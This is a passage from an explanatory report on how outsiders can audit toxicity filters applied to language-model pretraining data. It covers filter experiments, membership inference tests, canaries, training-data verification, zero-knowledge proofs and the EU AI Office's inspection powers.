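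The effects of pretraining choices can persist through at least some post-training, but how much is still unknown. The safety examples in this recipe dealt mainly with misuse and toxicity, not with the situations in the test, and the recipe didn't include reinforcement learning, which frontier developers use heavily. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, and the reported margins of error cover only different wordings of the questions. The models in the test also chose between two written options, which is very different from acting.

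For politics, the evidence is only correlational. Ceron and colleagues found that models' positions on eight policy issues closely match those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88. The match existed before post-training, but the pretraining and post-training data had the same political leaning, so their effects are hard to separate. Eight issues is also a small sample.

No one seems to have tested yet how a toxicity filter affects the way models treat people. The design that Tice and colleagues used would suit such a test. A researcher could train one model on C4 without the word-list filter and another on a copy in which repeats of other pages replace those the list would remove, then ask both models for advice on behalf of people from different groups. One of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, which a company could easily afford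 but a university would find expensive. A less costly option would be to continue training two copies of a finished model, one on the removed text and the other on ordinary text. That would measure the effect of putting the text back, which may not be the exact opposite of the effect of leaving it out from the start.

### How audits fail

**The removed text may be unavailable.** Auditors can usually recover web pages from Common Crawl, but not licensed books, private forums or a company's own crawl. Tools that help with an audit can also go offline. Dodge and colleagues built a search index for C4 but promised to keep it online only until the end of 2021.

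**The classifier has changed.** Longpre and colleagues did most of their Perspective scoring within a short period, which kept their own comparisons consistent but doesn't help anyone trying to repeat them. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rerun the team's toxicity filters or reproduce the Perspective row in Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark. Dolma's classifiers don't have this problem because anyone can download them.

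An audit can mislead if it runs a filter at a different stage than developers do. Both audits by Stranisci and co-workers applied the filters to lightly cleaned web text. Many real pipelines block adult sites by address first, which removes the pages that probably produced many of the flags before a word list or classifier runs. The audits may therefore overstate what those filters remove in practice, especially from text about women. Lucy and colleagues give a similar warning about their own study, which tested each filter separately although developers use several in a row.

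**The stand-in for identity is poor.** A model that learned dialects from tweets may misjudge web pages. So few pages are labeled "African American English" that even a tiny error rate on the rest could fill the group with song lyrics or adult spam and inflate its removal rate. Wikidata covers mostly famous people, and more men and Westerners than others. Anyone can write a sentence that mentions a transgender person, so a filter could treat such mentions fairly and still remove much of what transgender people write. "About" pages are more reliable because the owners describe themselves, but most websites don't state the owner's race or gender, and Lucy and colleagues chose not to guess. They could compare pastors with software engineers, and East Asia with northern Europe, but not the groups that critics of toxicity filters worry about most.

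## What outsiders can check when the data is secret

OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's training text or the filters it ran on that text, so auditors cannot rerun the filtering. Outsiders can still prompt the finished model, but its answers depend partly on what OpenAI left out of the pretraining corpus and partly on what it did to the model afterwards.

### Why the same answer can have several causes

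Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to complete a line from an old novel that contains a slur, and the chatbot leaves the word out. The researcher can't tell why from the reply alone. The developer may have removed text with that slur before pretraining, or kept the text and used post-training to teach the model not to repeat the word. It is also possible that the model wrote the word and a separate program that screens replies blocked it.

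A chatbot may omit a slur because a filter removed it from the training data or because post-training taught the model to avoid it. If the chatbot would omit the slur nine times out of ten in either case, then seeing it do so, even a thousand times, gives a researcher no reason to prefer one explanation. Statisticians call this an identification problem. It also arises with viewpoints. If a model argues well for open borders and badly against them, a filter may have removed writing against them from its training data, or post-training may have made the model cautious about arguing that side.

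A chatbot that can correctly define the slur must have been trained on text containing the word, but that doesn't rule out a filter against abusive posts, which would probably leave dictionaries, court reports and histories in place. An evasive answer doesn't show that the data was filtered either, because it could come from post-training.

More access narrows the possibilities further than better questions do:

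| What the researcher can use | Remaining explanations for the missing slur |
|---|---|
| The chatbot | Content filter, post-training, screening program, or a corpus that never had much text with the slur |
| The model's weights, run on the researcher's own computer | The same, without the screening program |
| The base model, meaning the model before post-training | Content filter, or a corpus that never had much text with the slur |
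| The corpus before and after the filter | None; the researcher can count what the filter removed |

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A membership inference test estimates whether a model trained on a particular text. Most tests start from the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token. Models tend to predict their training text slightly better than similar text they haven't seen, so the tester picks a cut-off and treats texts with a loss below it as training data.

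Researchers usually report accuracy as an AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A fair trial needs members and non-members that are otherwise alike. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its members from the text a model was trained on just before a saved checkpoint, and its non-members from the text used just after. Developers shuffle their training data, so both sets contain the same kind of text. The paper ran six published tests on Pythia, a family of fully open models, at five sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs all fell between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. With a cut-off that wrongly counted 1% of non-members as members, the tests caught between 0.6% and 2.5% of the members.

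Membership tests had scored much higher on some earlier benchmarks because the members and non-members also differed in other ways. One of these benchmarks, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Wang and colleagues cite a simple classifier that beat every membership test on WikiMIA by telling old articles from new ones, using only the words in each article and without querying a model. It identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members.

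In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried a method that needs far more computation. The tester trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. They trained more than 4,000 models on parts of C4 and used 128 for each test. The AUC reached 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters but only 0.553 for the largest, which had about a billion, although it didn't fall steadily with size. Repetition made the test more accurate, raising the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 when a 44-million-parameter model was trained twice on half as much text.

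This method clearly beats guessing, but an auditor of a secret model would struggle to use it. The reference models need much the same architecture, training setup and kind of data as the target, and frontier developers publish little about any of these.

*Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) reports the most striking contrary result, with AUCs of about 0.8 or more on six models. For GPT-4o on a set of fiction, the AUC was 0.985. After WikiMIA, scores like these are hard to accept as evidence about pretraining without proof that the members and non-members were otherwise alike. This is difficult to prove for GPT-4o because outsiders don't have a list of its pretraining texts.

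The tests are also likely to give weak results on large models. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), developers train bigger models on more data with fewer repetitions, so each text leaves a fainter trace. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) finds that the tests work markedly better on the smaller datasets that developers use for later fine-tuning. The tests may therefore be more useful for studying post-training than for studying a pretraining filter.

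Some researchers now test whole datasets instead of single texts, because weak signals from many texts can add up. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.553 and its scores follow a bell curve. The average scores of members and non-members then differ by about 0.19 standard deviations, which is too little to judge a single post. But if an auditor compared 1,000 posts from a forum with 1,000 similar posts that the model couldn't have seen, the difference would be more than four standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

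The auditor could then be fairly confident that the developer had used the forum. It would be harder to find out what a filter had removed from it, because removing a fifth of the posts would shrink the difference by about a fifth, but so could slightly weaker memorization of the training data.

### Why a missing document doesn't reveal a filter

Even a perfect membership test would show only that a document was missing, not why. The developer might never have collected it, or the website's owner might have asked crawlers to stay away. The developer might also have removed it because of its length, language or quality, or kept a near-copy instead.

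The word list removed about 4% of the pages missing from C4, so an auditor who blamed it for a missing page picked at random would usually be wrong. The word list is a more likely cause if the page was full of obscenities, but another rule might have removed that page first.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary tests can't prove that a document was in the training data either. A convincing test must have a low false alarm rate, and measuring that rate would require versions of the model trained without the document. Outsiders can't afford to train those versions and don't know what other data to train them on.

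The researchers suggest sounder methods, including canaries. A canary is a random string that someone publishes to check later whether a model predicts it better than similar strings they kept private. Because the published string was chosen at random, they can use the private ones to estimate how often the check gives a false alarm.

Canaries, which are random strings planted in text, could in principle test a filter, though nobody seems to have tried this. A researcher could publish several hundred web pages with a different string on each, and add insults to a random half of them. If a later model showed signs of training on the strings from the polite pages but not the others, the insults would probably be the reason. The experiment would have to begin before the developer collected its data, and a string that appears only once might affect the model too little to detect. The experiment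 also couldn't distinguish a toxicity filter from a quality classifier that gives low scores to abusive writing.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training text. If a model reproduces a long abusive passage word for word, that passage or a copy of it got past the filters. Failing to extract a passage doesn't show that the filters removed it, because models memorise only a small part of their training text.

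### What word statistics reveal about a base model

Developers of open-weight models often release the base model, which lets researchers rule out the effects of post-training and read the probability of every possible next token. Researchers can give the model the start of a sentence and measure how likely a slur is to come next.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how strongly a corpus's word frequencies affect a model. They compared each corpus with a benchmark using the cross-entropy of their words:

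UCE = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log *P*(*w*)

Here *Q*(*w*) is the word *w*'s share of the benchmark, *P*(*w*) is its share of the corpus, and the sum runs over all the words in the benchmark. A lower value means the benchmark's words appear more often in the corpus.

The researchers trained models with up to 3.36 billion parameters on C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText. Models scored higher on all ten benchmarks when their corpus had a lower cross-entropy. The corpora contained nearly all the benchmarks' words, so the differences came from how often each word appeared. A content filter may well leave similar evidence by making a word rarer without eliminating it.

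Kim and colleagues knew the corpus and predicted the scores, whereas an auditor would have to infer the corpus from them. The formula reduces thousands of word frequencies to one number, so many different corpora would give the same value. Model size and training methods also affect the scores.

Reading a slur's probability directly gives more detail but has the same identification problem. Suppose a slur appears 50 times per million words on forums and almost never elsewhere. One developer takes 2% of its text from forums and filters nothing. Another takes 10% from forums, and its filter removes 80% of the slur's appearances. In both corpora the slur appears once per million words, and the base models might well give it similar probabilities. To tell the two developers apart, an auditor would need to know how much forum text each one started with.

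### Access that would settle more

Developers could give outsiders better evidence without publishing the whole corpus.

| Form of access | What it would verify | Main cost | Tried on a large model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named outside party inspects the data | Removal rates, errors and effects on groups, if the party also sees the text before filtering | Secure premises and expert time | Not credited to any of the 41 entries in the 2026 disclosure audit |
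| Researchers send queries and receive counts | Removal rates for chosen words, websites or languages | Indexing the text before and after the filter | Apparently only on open corpora |
| Researchers read a random sample of removed text | The share of removals that were mistakes | A few days of reading, plus privacy and legal checks | Apparently only on open corpora |
| The developer publishes the classifier and threshold but not the corpus | How the filter treats any text an outsider chooses | Little work, but rivals and spammers also get the tool | Apertus published its classifiers, though its data is open too |
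| A trusted verifier checks the training records | Whether the model trained on the stated data | As little as 1.3% extra computing, plus full access to company secrets | On models with up to about a billion parameters |
| The developer supplies a cryptographic proof | A model's loss on chosen text, or its link to an approved dataset | Seconds or minutes of computing for each text | In part, at up to 13 billion parameters |

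**Inspection.** The zero in the first row means that the documentation didn't meet the requirement, and outsiders may still have examined the data. The indicator Islam and Zaman used requires at least one named organisation, financially independent of the developer, with direct access to the training data. Even the 14 fully open entries failed, although outsiders can download or rebuild the data for models such as Apertus and OLMo 3.

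The indicator also covers only data "used to build the model", which is what remains after filtering. An inspector with only this data could look for abuse that the filter missed, but couldn't read what it removed. To audit the filter, the inspector would also need the text as it was just before filtering.

**Queries.** A company could let outsiders query its data for document counts without showing them the documents. If its server reported that 50,000 documents mentioned a religious minority before filtering and 41,000 afterwards, an outsider could compare that 18% removal rate with the filter's overall rate. The company would probably refuse to report very small counts, because a search for one distinctive sentence could reveal whether it had copied a particular book. Dodge and colleagues built a search index for C4, which shows that indexing a large corpus is feasible. Islam and Zaman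 also point to *Data Portraits*, a 2023 proposal for records that let people check whether a text is in a corpus.

A company that picks its own sample of removed documents can pick flattering examples. To prevent this, it could number all the removed documents and publish a digital fingerprint of the list before an auditor chooses some at random to inspect. If the company later swapped a document, the fingerprint would no longer match. The company could still leave embarrassing documents off the list, so the auditor should also check that the list's length matches the published removal rate.

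An auditor with only the classifier and its threshold could score a large sample of Common Crawl and see whose writing the filter removes most often. The removal rate would only approximate the company's own, because the company may use other sources and run other filters first. The auditor would also have to trust that the company used the classifier it published. Among the frontier developers' tools, OpenAI's Moderation API comes closest to allowing this check, but auditors don't have the version and threshold that OpenAI used.

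### Proving what a model trained on

An inspector also has to know that the model was trained on the data the developer shows. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give a trusted verifier its data, its code and the copies of the model it saved during training. Repeating the whole training run would take too much computation, so the verifier repeats only a few short stretches and checks that they lead from one saved copy to the next. The developer must also fix the order of the data and the random starting point in advance, which makes it harder to invent a false training history.

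A check that takes less computation relies on models briefly memorizing text they have just trained on. The measure is the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on the text in question. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, it was highest just after the model had trained on the text and then fell.

The verifier can use that jump to estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. The verifier first finds the level that 10% of jumps for unseen texts fall below. If the developer had skipped all the claimed data, about 10% of its jumps would also fall below that level. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the data (2% ÷ 10%).

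This test could help investigate a complaint about filtering. If a company claimed to have kept most forum posts in a minority dialect, a verifier could run the test on those posts and compare the results with those for posts in the same dialect that the model had never seen. But the method would almost certainly miss a discrepancy of only a few documents, and Choi and colleagues don't claim it can withstand every form of cheating. The company would also have to show its data and weights to someone else.

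Zero-knowledge proofs are meant to avoid that by letting a company prove a statement about secret data or weights without revealing them. Proving every step of training is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. Pythia's training took 143,000 steps. Proving them all at that speed would take about four years, and a language model's steps would be slower to prove.

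Liang and colleagues leave training out of the proof. The company first commits to its weights, which prevents it from changing them later. The auditor then chooses some texts, and the company proves the committed model's loss on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on sequences of 512 tokens. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

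An auditor could use this to compare a secret model's loss on 1,000 abusive posts and 1,000 polite ones. Generating a separate proof for each post would take about three days for the 13-billion-parameter model. The auditor could then trust the numbers, but either filtering or post-training could still explain a high loss on abusive posts. The company could rule out post-training by committing to its base model instead, if the auditor could confirm that it was the base model.

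*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a proof that links a model to a dataset an authority has approved, without revealing the dataset or proving each training step. The method was designed for regulated fields such as healthcare. For a web corpus, someone would first have to examine and approve the data, and the proof wouldn't show what a filter had removed before the approval.

### What the AI Office can demand

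Unlike researchers, the AI Office doesn't have to rely on a company's cooperation. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers must keep, which has to describe how they filtered their data, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply with the Act. For instance, it could ask OpenAI which of the measures listed after "may include" in its summary it actually used for GPT-6 Astra. The Commission can fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a reply should be more reliable than a sentence in a system card.

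It is less certain that the Commission could insist on a threshold or a removal rate, since the Act mentions neither. A company might argue that the Commission doesn't need these figures to assess compliance. The Commission could reasonably answer that it can't judge a description of a filter without knowing how much the filter removed.

If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate systemic risks, but a filter that removes too much dialect would probably not count as one. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

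The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what inspectors may see, including source code, model weights and the systems that host the model. Their access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also require a company to switch off logging of what the inspectors do.

Training data isn't on the list. The list isn't exhaustive, and some employees presumably can read the corpus, so the Commission has a decent argument for seeing it. A company could reply that these powers are for inspecting a model, and the corpus isn't part of it. The Commission's notice on the public summary might help the company, because it rules out checking whether specific content was in the training data. Source code may be enough for some purposes, since a filter's code would usually contain its threshold and its place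 in the pipeline. If the Commission obtained the base model's weights, they would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

These powers don't yet cover every model. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, they follow the same timetable as the duty to publish a summary, so they apply to GPT-6 Astra now but to o3 only from August 2027.

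The public may never learn what an inspection finds. The July regulation binds the independent experts to the same confidentiality as regulators. Nothing in the regulation or in Articles 91 and 92 requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. The Commission can disclose information that a company calls confidential once it has opened formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, but only if it decides that the information isn't a business secret or that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. It must first give the company a week to object.
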